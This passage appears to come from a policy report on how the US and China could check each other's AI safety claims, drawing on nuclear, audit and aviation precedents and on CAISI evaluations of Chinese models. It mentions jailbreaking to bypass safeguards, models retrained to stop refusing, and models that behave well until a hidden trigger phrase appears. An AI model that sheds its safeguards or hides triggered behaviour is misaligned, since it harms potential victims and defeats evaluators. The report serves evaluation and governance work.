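But the nuclear comparison is weak evidence of how a regulator would respond to a breach ordered by its own government. China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state, and it decides which of its civil facilities the IAEA may inspect. The United States has a similar arrangement. Both countries' weapons programmes are publicly known, and the non-proliferation treaty does not forbid them, so their civil regulators have never had to choose between reporting a secret, forbidden programme to the IAEA and staying loyal to their government. An AI regulator would face that choice if its government secretly built a model it had promised not to build. Even for civil facilities,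 the IAEA sends its own inspectors, so the nuclear case offers little support for relying on a national regulator alone.

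## What earlier reliance on another state's inspectors shows

Governments have relied on one another's declarations and officials for information about germ weapons, nuclear fuel, company accounts and airliners. The Soviet Union abused that reliance on germ weapons for more than fifteen years. Brazil and Argentina avoided the problem by inspecting each other's nuclear plants. American regulators refused to rely on Chinese oversight of auditors, and got access to the auditors only after Congress threatened to ban Chinese companies from American stock markets. China's aviation regulator relied heavily on American safety approvals until March 2019, when it grounded an American airliner model before American regulators did.

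### The Soviet germ weapons programme

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, making or keeping biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and was a member when it took effect in 1975. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the convention as resting on members' commitments and voluntary exchanges of information, with no formal process for inspection. The other members therefore had to take the Soviet government's word about its own laboratories.

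The Soviet government was secretly expanding its germ weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines, while military laboratories continued their own work. In 1975 Soviet diplomats told a disarmament conference in Geneva that their country had no biological weapons. From 1987 the government also filed the yearly declarations that members of the Biological Weapons Convention had agreed to exchange. Its declarations listed laboratories that handled dangerous microbes but left out the weapons programme.

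In April 1979 an accident nearly exposed the secret Soviet biological weapons program. Anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1988 they sent senior doctors, including one who had treated victims, to present the evidence in the United States. Some American scientists found the account plausible, among them the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson. He later led the team that disproved it by showing that the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the military site.

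Sheehan hopes that American and Chinese experts can judge each other's seriousness by talking in detail. The doctors' visit is a reason to doubt how much such talks can reveal, because the doctors knew a great deal about anthrax and could answer questions about real patients.

The truth about the Soviet biological weapons programme came out mainly through people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, where their hosts still denied making weapons. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspectors.

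The Soviet government would have sent much the same declarations if it had kept its promise, so the declarations gave other states almost no reason to change their estimate of whether it was cheating. A Chinese or American statement that no military model crosses a red line would be similarly weak evidence if nobody outside the government could check it.

AI is easier to monitor than biological weapons work in one respect. A state can hide a weapons line inside an ordinary vaccine factory, whereas a very large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. But a secret AI project might need only a few hundred people, so there would be fewer who might talk than at Biopreparat and the military laboratories, which employed tens of thousands.

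Like Russia, the United States has resisted inspection. Wasil and colleagues note that it rejected a proposed method of verifying the convention because it shared its drug companies' concern about trade secrets.

### Brazil and Argentina inspect each other

Brazil and Argentina competed for decades to lead South America in nuclear technology. Their military governments sped up their nuclear programs in the 1970s and early 1980s, and many foreign experts feared that one or both would build a bomb. *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) describes how the rivalry eased. The two countries settled a dispute over dams in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, and their engineers began to meet informally. In the mid-1980s, after both countries had returned to civilian rule, a joint working group met every month to design a common system of accounting for nuclear material.

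In 1991 Brazil and Argentina created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country's experts inspect the other's plants. The inspectors spend most of their time working ordinary jobs in their own country's nuclear sector, so they know the machinery well. The agency has no laboratories of its own, and a sample from Brazil may go to an Argentine laboratory.

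The inspectors compare a plant's records with its reports to the agency, count and weigh nuclear material, take samples, and check seals and cameras. *30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021), written by people who worked for the agency, counts more than 3,200 inspections in the agency's first three decades. In 2020, despite the pandemic, the agency carried out 114. These took 889 inspector-days including preparation and follow-up, roughly the yearly work of four full-time staff. Dunlap puts the agency's budget at about $5 million a year, half of what CAISI gets.

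If inspectors find a discrepancy, the agency's staff follow it up with the national authority. If they cannot resolve it, it may become an "anomaly", which goes to a commission of two Argentines and two Brazilians. The commission tells the country concerned, and must inform both governments if it finds a breach of the treaty. With two members each, Brazil could not dismiss an Argentine complaint by outvoting the Argentine members, but the two sides could deadlock.

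The IAEA also inspects the plants. Since 1994 it has worked with the joint agency much as it works with national systems elsewhere, making its own measurements and reaching its own conclusions. Marzo and colleagues report about forty sets of common procedures for sharing equipment. Sharing saves money, but tampering with a shared camera could mislead both agencies.

Under this arrangement, Argentina does not have to believe Brazil's national regulator, because Argentine inspectors have been inside the Brazilian plants. The rest of the world relies partly on the joint agency, with good reason, since Argentine and Brazilian inspectors would each want to catch the other country cheating. The IAEA also takes its own measurements, which guard against the two countries cheating together. If American and Chinese testers ever examined models jointly, third countries could likewise give their shared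 findings more weight than a report from either government alone.

Secrecy still caused trouble in 2004, when Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying that it had to protect its own technology. The two sides agreed to keep the centrifuges mostly out of sight but let inspectors check the material passing through the plant. Inspectors can do this for nuclear fuel by weighing what goes in and what comes out. An AI inspector might similarly accept not seeing a model's parameters if there were another reliable way to test it, but there is no equivalent measurement of how dangerous a model is.

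No one has shown that either country diverted nuclear material after 1991. This good record is weak evidence that the system would catch a determined cheat, because both governments had largely lost interest in a bomb by the time they set it up. The two officials who planned the agency's inspections told Dunlap that the agency had needed compatible technical systems, political and military confidence, and a willingness to accept strict inspection. One of them, Sonia Fernández Moreno, doubted that the arrangement would work elsewhere. She said trust began among engineers and only later reached the politicians.

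The United States and China have much less of that trust, and their AI companies compete for the same customers. An OpenAI engineer who inspected DeepSeek would understand what she saw, but she might also learn something useful to OpenAI. So the two governments would probably have to send officials or academics instead, who might know less about how a leading developer trains its models.

### American inspectors and Chinese auditors

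In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, wherever those firms are based. It now works in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for years the Chinese government kept it from inspecting fully in mainland China and Hong Kong.

China offered something very close to indirect verification. Rules it issued in 2009 required foreign inspections on the mainland to be led by Chinese regulators or to rely on their results (Lee, 2022, *Updates on Audit Oversight Cooperation Between U.S. PCAOB and Chinese Authorities*). According to The Accountant, Peking University professor Paul Gillis expected China to hold out for "regulatory equivalence", in which the Americans would stop asking to inspect and would rely on Chinese regulators.

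The Americans insisted on doing their own inspections. A 2013 memorandum covered sharing information for enforcement but did not settle the question of inspections. The two sides tried a pilot inspection of one mainland firm in 2016. Lee writes that the PCAOB could not finish it because Chinese authorities withheld some papers and blacked out parts of others, citing sensitive information or state secrets.

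Chinese officials give a different account. The China Securities Regulatory Commission, the country's stock market regulator, said it had helped the Americans review the firm's quality controls and the audit papers of three listed companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s securities regulator signals willingness to work with US over audit inspections*. In Caixin Global's *China was never an obstacle to US getting audit working papers* (2020), the commission's chairman, Yi Huiman, called joint inspections a common international practice and said a solution was possible if Washington truly wanted one.

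In December 2020 the United States passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. If a foreign government blocked inspections of audit firms for three years in a row, American markets would have to stop trading the shares of companies that used those firms. A year later the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB, 2021) formally found that China was blocking inspections. The finding covered dozens of audit firms, 15 of which had recently signed reports for 191 companies worth about $1.9 trillion. According to Flook (2021), in *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations*, Chinese officials had insisted on reviewing audit papers before any American saw them. The board had reached workable agreements with more than 20 other foreign authorities, some of them under similar laws. In a statement published by the State Council of China, China's regulator replied that the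 board's report did not reflect the regulator's efforts objectively.

China's position then softened quickly. In April 2022 its regulator moved to drop the rule that Chinese agencies must lead inspections or supply the results, as IFLR's *PRIMER* reports. In August the two sides signed an agreement that set three conditions, according to PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022). The Americans would choose which firms and audits to examine without consulting Chinese officials. They would see complete papers and could keep what they needed. They could also interview anyone involved in the audits.

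The right to choose which audits to inspect matters a great deal. Suppose the audits of ten of those 191 companies contained serious hidden problems. Eight audits picked at random would include at least one of the ten about 35 per cent of the time. Officials who knew about the ten and could influence the choice could cut that chance to zero, even if the inspectors read every page of the eight audits they saw.

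More than 30 American staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong testing the agreement. They examined eight audits, including some of large state-owned companies and some of a kind that China had previously refused to show. In December the board declared that it had complete access. Its chair, Erica Williams, credited the new law's leverage and warned that access was not "a clean bill of health" for the audit firms (PCAOB, 2022). China's regulator credited cooperation between the two sides, Xinhua Silk Road reports. The timing supports Williams's explanation, since the Chinese rules had stood for more than a decade and gave way within two years of the law.

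The PCAOB published its first inspection findings in 2023. It found that auditors had failed to gather enough evidence for their conclusions in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits it inspected on the mainland, and in three of the four by PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. This did not mean that the companies' accounts were false, but serious faults had gone uncorrected while foreign investors had only Chinese inspections to rely on. The PCAOB said the results resembled those of its first inspections in other countries, so they are not evidence that Chinese oversight was unusually bad. The first outside inspection of American or Chinese AI testing might find faults just as serious, and the rival would be wrong to treat every one as a sign of bad faith.

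China kept its role as an intermediary. Its regulator said that audit papers would pass through the Chinese side and that Chinese officials would take part in interviews. Lee also notes that inspectors may view certain restricted data only in private. AI inspectors could use a similar rule for dangerous test answers. However, an engineer might not speak freely about a forbidden model with an official from her own government in the room.

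Some companies left before the inspectors arrived. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including the oil giants PetroChina and Sinopec, said they would withdraw from the New York Stock Exchange. Lee reads this as a likely sign that China put national security above the benefits of an American listing. A government could similarly keep its most sensitive AI projects from inspectors by moving them into the army, while opening its commercial developers to them.

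The access also needs defending. In February 2026 Paul Atkins, who chairs the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said that new members of the board would look into suspicions that China was gaming the deal, according to Roland's *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (2026). In October Demetrios Logothetis became the first chairman of the board to visit the mainland. He watched his inspectors at work in Shanghai and met senior Chinese regulators in Beijing, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) ("PCAOB carries out audit inspections in Shanghai as its chairman looks on"). China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) describes the visit as part of an effort to keep the agreement going.

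### China grounds the Boeing 737 MAX

With airliners, China relied on an American regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. Other countries' regulators also had to approve the aircraft, but they relied heavily on the FAA's work, as is normal in aviation. Few had the staff to examine a complicated foreign aircraft from scratch.

The FAA in turn relied on Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down without a command from the pilots, and a single faulty sensor could trigger it. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not fully understand the change. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA officials about the software, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge.

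A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the public did not learn of the estimate until a congressional hearing in December 2019.

On 10 March 2019 a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. China's aviation regulator grounded the country's 96 aircraft of that model the next day, pointing out that both crashes had involved new aircraft shortly after takeoff. The same day, the FAA told other countries that the model was still airworthy. The European Union and many other governments grounded it on 12 March. The FAA followed on 13 March, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site.

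Politics is a poor explanation for China's decision, though the trade war with the United States meant an American could suspect that Beijing had political reasons to embarrass Boeing. The crashes really were similar, and many other governments reached the same decision within two days.

The lesson for AI from this case is that an honest regulator can still miss a dangerous fault. The United States had no secret plan to sell dangerous aircraft, and its regulator was among the most respected in the world. An ICAO-style audit would probably have rated it highly. The regulator missed the fault because it depended on what the manufacturer told it and had approved a system that its own staff only partly understood. CAISI and the CAC also depend on information from developers, whose models are harder to understand than an airliner's software.

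The case also shows how a relying state can protect itself. China's regulator could notice two similar crashes in five months without Boeing's design files, and it had the power to act. Many regulators were more careful afterwards. The FAA cleared the modified aircraft in November 2020, but European officials made their own test flights and waited until January 2021. China approved the changes in December 2021, and its airlines resumed passenger flights with the aircraft only in January 2023.

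China could protect its passengers by grounding the aircraft in China, but banning a dangerous American model there would not protect the country in the same way, because a criminal in a third country could still use the model to attack a Chinese hospital. An airline can also park a faulty aircraft until someone repairs it, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

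### How the four cases compare

| Case | Did the state itself have a motive to cheat? | Could the relying side check independently? | Did refusal have a price? | Did failures become visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet germ weapons | Yes, its military wanted the weapons | No, apart from spying | Very little | Only after many years, mainly through defectors |
| Brazil and Argentina | Much less by 1991 than before | Yes, through each other's inspectors and the IAEA | Yes, it would breach treaties and revive suspicion | No diversion has come to light |
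| Chinese auditors | Mostly a motive to keep secrets | Not fully until 2022 | Yes, after the 2020 law | Yes, once inspectors had access |
| Boeing 737 MAX | No, though Boeing had a motive to hide faults | Partly, but design information came from Boeing and the FAA | Yes, other states could ban the aircraft | Yes, through two crashes |

The Soviet case differs from the other three in the state's motive. In those three, the main danger by the time of the events was a company's negligence or dishonesty, or a government's wish for secrecy, so they are a better guide to company breaches of AI red lines than to state-ordered ones. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, makes a similar distinction within nuclear verification, between checking that a civilian programme is really civilian and checking that states respect limits on their weapons. He finds that people who borrow nuclear examples for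 AI often conflate the two. An American who cites the Brazilian-Argentine agency as a model for checking China's military AI would make that mistake.

Independent checks worked best when the relying side chose what to look at. The board picked its own audits, and the IAEA makes its own measurements in Brazil and Argentina. In the aviation case, the conclusion foreign regulators received from the FAA rested on Boeing's information, so asking the FAA to repeat it would not have helped them. If a company, a testing body and a government all pass on the same developer's claim, the verifier has only one piece of evidence.

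The long delay over auditors did not come from a lack of technology, since inspectors have always been able to read accounts. Panda likewise thinks the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. Better tools for examining chips and models would remove some objections to AI inspection, but a government that did not want inspectors could raise others.

The American threat worked because Chinese companies wanted American investors and because the law set a deadline. A similar threat would be harder to make over AI. Washington could offer or withhold advanced chips, but this would tie safety to trade, which Sheehan advises against. The United States also applied most of the pressure in the dispute over auditors, whereas a red-lines agreement would require it to allow checks on its own developers. Congress has shown that it will punish a foreign government for refusing inspection,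 but has given no sign that it would accept the same treatment from Beijing.

A state can refuse inspections it has agreed to if refusing has too few consequences. Russia stopped American inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas in response, while both countries said they would still respect the treaty's limits on weapons. Each then had to judge whether the other was keeping its promise without the inspections meant to verify it.

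Whether anyone noticed a failure depended heavily on luck. A defector exposed the Soviet programme, and an exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, before IAEA inspectors had found it. The 737 MAX's fault became public because plane crashes are highly visible and investigators recover the flight recorders, but an AI model could cross a red line without leaving similar physical evidence.

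## How far outsiders can check a regulator's reports

An AI verifier can sometimes obtain the model itself, though it cannot count on a crash or a defector to expose a false report. When a company releases an open-weight model, a rival government can download it, test it and compare the results with what the company's regulator reported. American officials have tested Chinese models since 2025, mostly by downloading them. Chinese officials have less to download because the strongest American models are closed. Beijing has now proposed export controls that could also reduce what Americans can download.

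### Checking a verdict with a download

Suppose China's regulator reports that a new open-weight model cannot carry out a cyberattack on its own. American testers can download the model, run it on their own computers and tell it to attack a simulated network. They don't need permission, and the developer cannot see what they ask. They can make as many attempts as they can pay for, and they can retrain the model so that it stops refusing. If the model then takes over the network, the regulator's report was wrong.

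The tests also help the verifier judge the regulator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a verifier thinks a regulator is equally likely to be careful or lax. Of the models a careful regulator passes, 2 per cent should have failed, compared with 20 per cent for a lax one. The verifier downloads eight models that the regulator has passed and tests them reliably. If it agrees with all eight verdicts, the chance that the regulator is careful rises from 50 to about 84 per cent. If it finds one wrong verdict, the chance falls to about 29 per cent.

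The verifier can then adjust how much it trusts the regulator's reports on models that outsiders cannot download. But the regulator knows which models are open, so it could test those carefully and approve the others with little scrutiny. The American audit inspectors avoided this problem by choosing which Chinese audits to examine. With AI models, developers determine what outsiders can examine by deciding which models to release.

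The verifier also needs a verdict specific enough for a test to contradict. The CAC mostly tests for forbidden content, so finding that an approved chatbot was good at hacking would not contradict its approval. The CAICT study of 15 open-source coding models would be a better candidate for checking, because CAICT tested whether the models would write attack software. If CAICT published its test requests and named the two models it rated high risk, American testers could download those two and repeat the tests.

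### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI, whose mandate includes assessing foreign AI, published its first results on Chinese models in September 2025. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 public and private benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

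Much of the evaluation did not concern red lines. CAISI also compared the models' prices and counted how often they repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, which the DeepSeek models did four times as often. That December, *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) reported that Moonshot's model was highly censored in Chinese but much less so in English.

*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026) better shows how outsiders can check a claim. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American models about two months old, but CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on one science benchmark, which suggests it was running the model properly. DeepSeek's published scores may therefore have been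 accurate but made the model look better than it was, because the company chose which benchmarks to report.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, soon after its release in June. Z.ai had published no results on hacking or on the model's safeguards. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. It refused most openly malicious requests. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on browser software and didn't say that the purpose was malicious.

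GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive questions about biology more often and in more detail than the American models did. CAISI measured only whether the model answered and how detailed the answers were, not whether they were correct, so the result doesn't show how close the model came to the red line on weapons. A model that confidently gave wrong instructions would have scored badly on this test even though it would be little use to a weapon-maker.

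In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in one of ten attempts the model completed "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network that UK AISI had used to test Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone told it to and gave it a way into the network.

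That finding is directly relevant to the Beijing red line on cyberattacks, although the line concerns attacks that cause serious harm and the simulated network had no active defenders. Two honest testers could still disagree about such a model, because a model that succeeds in a tenth of its attempts has about a 35 per cent chance of failing all ten.

| Chinese model | Results published | American models in the comparison | Result on hacking |
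|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and hacking tasks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | 40 per cent on the Cybench benchmark; GPT-5 scored 73.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About 32 per cent of a set of hard hacking challenges, estimated from a sample; GPT-5.5 scored 71 |
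| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 21 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on browser software; Mythos Preview scored 57 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Leading closed models | 32 per cent on ExploitBench; the American models averaged 76 |

### Reasons for caution about CAISI's results

When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called it a comparison of American and "adversary AI" and said it showed that American AI "dominates". His remarks gave Chinese readers, who already had reason to suspect CAISI's motives, another reason to do so, though the evaluation's numbers may still be right.

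CAISI's reports are harder to check when they rely on private benchmarks. CAISI keeps some of its tests secret, including its biology questions and a software test called PortBench. It can trust these scores more because developers cannot train their models on questions they have never seen, but nobody in Beijing can repeat the tests. Outsiders can repeat the public benchmarks. Since the Chinese models are downloadable, a laboratory in China or Brazil could run ExploitBench on GLM-5.2 and compare its score with CAISI's.

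An outsider who repeats a regulator's test might not get exactly the same score. CAISI's July report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench. Two weeks later, the comparison with Kimi K3 put the same model at 24.4 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The difference is small when the best American models average 76 per cent, but if an agreement set the limit at 23 per cent, one score would be within it and the other would exceed it.

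Other testers' results only partly match CAISI's. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 roughly equal to leading American models. The firms tested its ability to investigate security problems and find vulnerabilities, while CAISI gave more weight to exploiting them, so both results could be correct. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. This fits CAISI's finding on GLM-5.2, though Beijing might not regard a British institute as independent.

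The comparison of safeguards needs more care because CAISI tested the American models with their companies' filters and the Chinese models without any. This is a fair way to judge what a criminal could do with a downloaded copy. It is a poor guide to how DeepSeek's or Moonshot's own chatbot would respond, since the company may filter its answers.

### What Chinese testers can check

Chinese testers can download American open-weight models too, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4. But Beijing most needs to know about the most capable American models, and UK AISI writes that the most capable models in its tests have consistently been closed. In CAISI's December 2025 figures, gpt-oss scored 49.5 per cent on Cybench, well below the 73.5 per cent scored by GPT-5, a closed model. A Chinese official who judged American hacking abilities from gpt-oss would have badly underestimated them.

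Chinese testers have to use an online service to test models they can't download. PACEbench, the hacking test from Shanghai AI Lab, could in principle work on any model that a tester can reach this way. But the company can see the questions, change the model from one day to the next, and close the account. The US government can also cut off access, which it can't do once a model has been downloaded. In June 2026, it barred Anthropic from giving any foreigner access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

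A Chinese tester with an ordinary account would also face safeguards that CAISI can avoid. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that had the surrounding filters switched off. With those filters on, the tester could not tell from a refusal whether the model was able to build an attack.

Chinese authorities have warned that Anthropic's software has security flaws, but the warning concerned surveillance of users, which is not one of the Beijing red lines. To judge whether an American model crosses those lines, China depends more on what developers and Western institutes publish. The United States has the reverse problem, since it can often get a Chinese model but seldom the developer's test results.

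This imbalance could make an agreement harder to reach. If both governments promised to accept checks on open-weight models, Americans could examine many of China's best models, while Chinese officials would mostly examine America's second-best. Beijing could reasonably ask for something in return, such as supervised access to closed American models.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. China's Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) ("Announcement No. 48 of 2026") opened the draft to public comment until 15 November. It also introduced a registration rule that took effect at once and applies until the revised list comes into force. A Chinese company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology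 abroad or licenses it for use there, and also if a foreign owner is taking control of the technology. The company reports who is involved, where the technology is going, what it is for and what it will cost. The announcement does not list safety tests among these details.

China's draft controls cover large models that meet any of several thresholds. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) lists three: 10^26 training operations, 2 trillion parameters, or a world top-ten ranking in certain assessments. It adds, citing Reuters, that the draft does not specify which rankings count. California's SB 53 also uses the 10^26 figure. The controls would therefore apply to roughly the models that a foreign verifier would most want to download.

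Most downloads would probably continue. A commerce ministry spokesperson, quoted by Xinhua, said companies releasing AI technology openly would qualify for automatic licences, which officials would grant almost as soon as a company applied. Technology already public would fall outside the controls, so the models CAISI has tested so far would stay available. The interim rule evidently did not stop DeepSeek and MiniMax. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), citing Yuyuan Tantian, reports that both had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October.

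But a licensing system would let Beijing delay or refuse a release, and officials could narrow the automatic licence later. The draft would also ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) ("Two ministries propose to ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies") adds that the bans would cover models trained on what China classes as "core data", and high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work.

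The spokesperson did not say whether a general-purpose model that is good at hacking would count. In August, Z.ai held back the parameters of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By 22 October anyone could download it, as EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) notes. If the final rules kept future models like it in China, foreign testers would lose access to the models nearest the red line on cyberattacks. They might then find nothing wrong in the harmless models they could still download, but they would learn very little from that.

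But a red line on cyberattacks may require keeping such a model off the internet. The spokesperson said the controls were meant to keep hacking tools from criminals and other non-state groups, an aim that Washington shares. An American official might have to choose between a public release, which would let anyone test the model but would be more dangerous, and restrictions that only Chinese officials can see.

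Foreign testers would still have some access, because the draft does not cover use through a website, an app or a programming interface. Chinese testers now have the same kind of access to closed American models.

### A proposal to start with open-weight models

Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper proposed in June 2026 that the two governments start their cooperation with open-weight models. They argue in The Wire China that researchers anywhere can inspect these models and check whether they meet a standard, so neither side has to trust the other or build special equipment first.

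They also think the two governments want similar things. The Trump administration's AI plan endorses open models as a source of innovation, and China has made them central to its industrial strategy. Both would suffer if someone used an open model for a serious attack, because the public might turn against all open models. Chinese companies made 41 per cent of the models downloaded from Hugging Face, the largest Western site for sharing them, even though China blocks the site. A dangerous model can therefore spread far beyond the country that produced it, whatever either government does at its border.

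Loke and Casper would start with regular meetings rather than a treaty. Technical and policy experts from both countries, advised by developers, would discuss their main worries and what had worked. If the meetings went well, the group could write shared standards for high-risk open models and later help prepare red lines for closed models too. Each side could also test the models under discussion, whereas officials in Sheehan's scheme judge each other's seriousness mainly by talking.

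Loke and Casper recognise that either government might use safety standards to hurt the other. Chinese policymakers value open models partly because they reduce the effect of American chip controls, and American officials worry about China's lead in them. A strict standard for open models would affect Chinese companies more, because they release more of their best models openly. MacCarthy and Schonander's warning applies here, since Beijing may see any such standard as an attempt to hold back its industry.

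The proposal also has a timing problem, because a foreign tester can usually download a model only after its public release. If the tester then finds that the model helps people make a biological weapon, the two governments know that someone has crossed a red line, but they cannot recall the copies. Testing after release can expose a careless regulator and make it more careful next time, but it cannot keep the first dangerous model off the internet. That requires testing before release, for which the verifier still depends on the developer and its regulator unless they give foreign testers early access.

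### Services, hidden behaviour and unreleased models

The copy of a model that a verifier tests may differ from the service that people use. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers. It did not test Z.ai's online service, and it warns that the service might have given different results, especially on safeguards. A Chinese regulator might approve the service with its filters while CAISI found the model dangerous without them, and both could be right. The two governments would have to agree on which version a red line applied to.

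For newer models, there may be no copy to compare. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* (2026) records that Z.ai offered GLM-5.3 through its own service before the parameters were public. During those weeks, a foreign tester could only send prompts to the service and could not independently confirm which model produced the replies.

Even testers who have a model's parameters can miss things. In a report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published in November, Republican chairmen warn that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The chairmen want Americans to rely less on Chinese models, but their point is sound and applies equally to American ones. A model might behave well until a prompt contains a particular phrase, and testers could run thousands of tasks without using that phrase.

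CAISI's method probably understates what a determined user could do with GLM-5.2, because CAISI did not remove the refusals that Z.ai had trained into the model. CAISI therefore describes its findings on safeguards as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

Outsiders can learn even less about a company's unreleased models from testing its open ones. If Kimi K3 can take over a weakly defended network, Moonshot's later models probably can too, so a bad result is some evidence about unreleased models. A good result does not show that those models are safe, since the company may have kept its most capable model private because it was dangerous.

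Military models are harder for outsiders to check. An army that wanted a model for attacking power grids could retrain a public one on secret data. American testers might download the same public model, find that it crossed no red line and agree with everything the CAC had said about it, yet learn nothing about the retrained version. Chinese testers could likewise test gpt-oss without learning what the Pentagon had made from it.

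## Transparency measures that would strengthen the evidence

A rival cannot download a closed model or a military one, so it has to rely on what the other government reports. Governments could make those reports harder to fake or misread without letting inspectors into their laboratories. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called for more transparency between the two leading AI powers (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The two governments have since agreed to warn each other of AI incidents, but they have many other options for increasing transparency.

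A measure strengthens the evidence if it lowers the chance that a rival would still receive a clean report after a breach. The table lists nine measures, ordered roughly from least to most intrusive. Most of them would help mainly with breaches by companies.

| Measure | Problem it addresses | Help against a company breach | Help against a state-ordered breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing test methods and pass marks | The rival cannot tell what "passed" means | Some | Almost none |
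| Reporting each model's results with a code that identifies the version | The company may use a different version from the one tested | Some | Almost none |
| Exchanging results on shared tests | Two regulators may measure different things | Some | Almost none |
| Having both sides' institutes test the same open-weight model | The testers may be careless or unskilled | Some | Almost none |
| Peer review of the regulator | The regulator may lack staff, powers or records | A lot | A little, by showing which projects are exempt |
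| Observers from a third country | Officials may change or withhold a result | A lot | A little |
| Protected channels for staff | The developer may hide a breach from the regulator | A lot | Some, if staff can reach someone abroad |
| Incident notification | The government may keep a breach to itself | Some | None, as researchers have designed it |
| Secure computing | The rival has to trust whoever ran the test | A lot | Some, if the state submits the model |

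### What rivals can share safely

Governments will reject a measure that gives away too much. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines four ways joint work on AI safety could harm a country. Such work could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets (such as weak points in a power grid) or give a rival an opening for sabotage.

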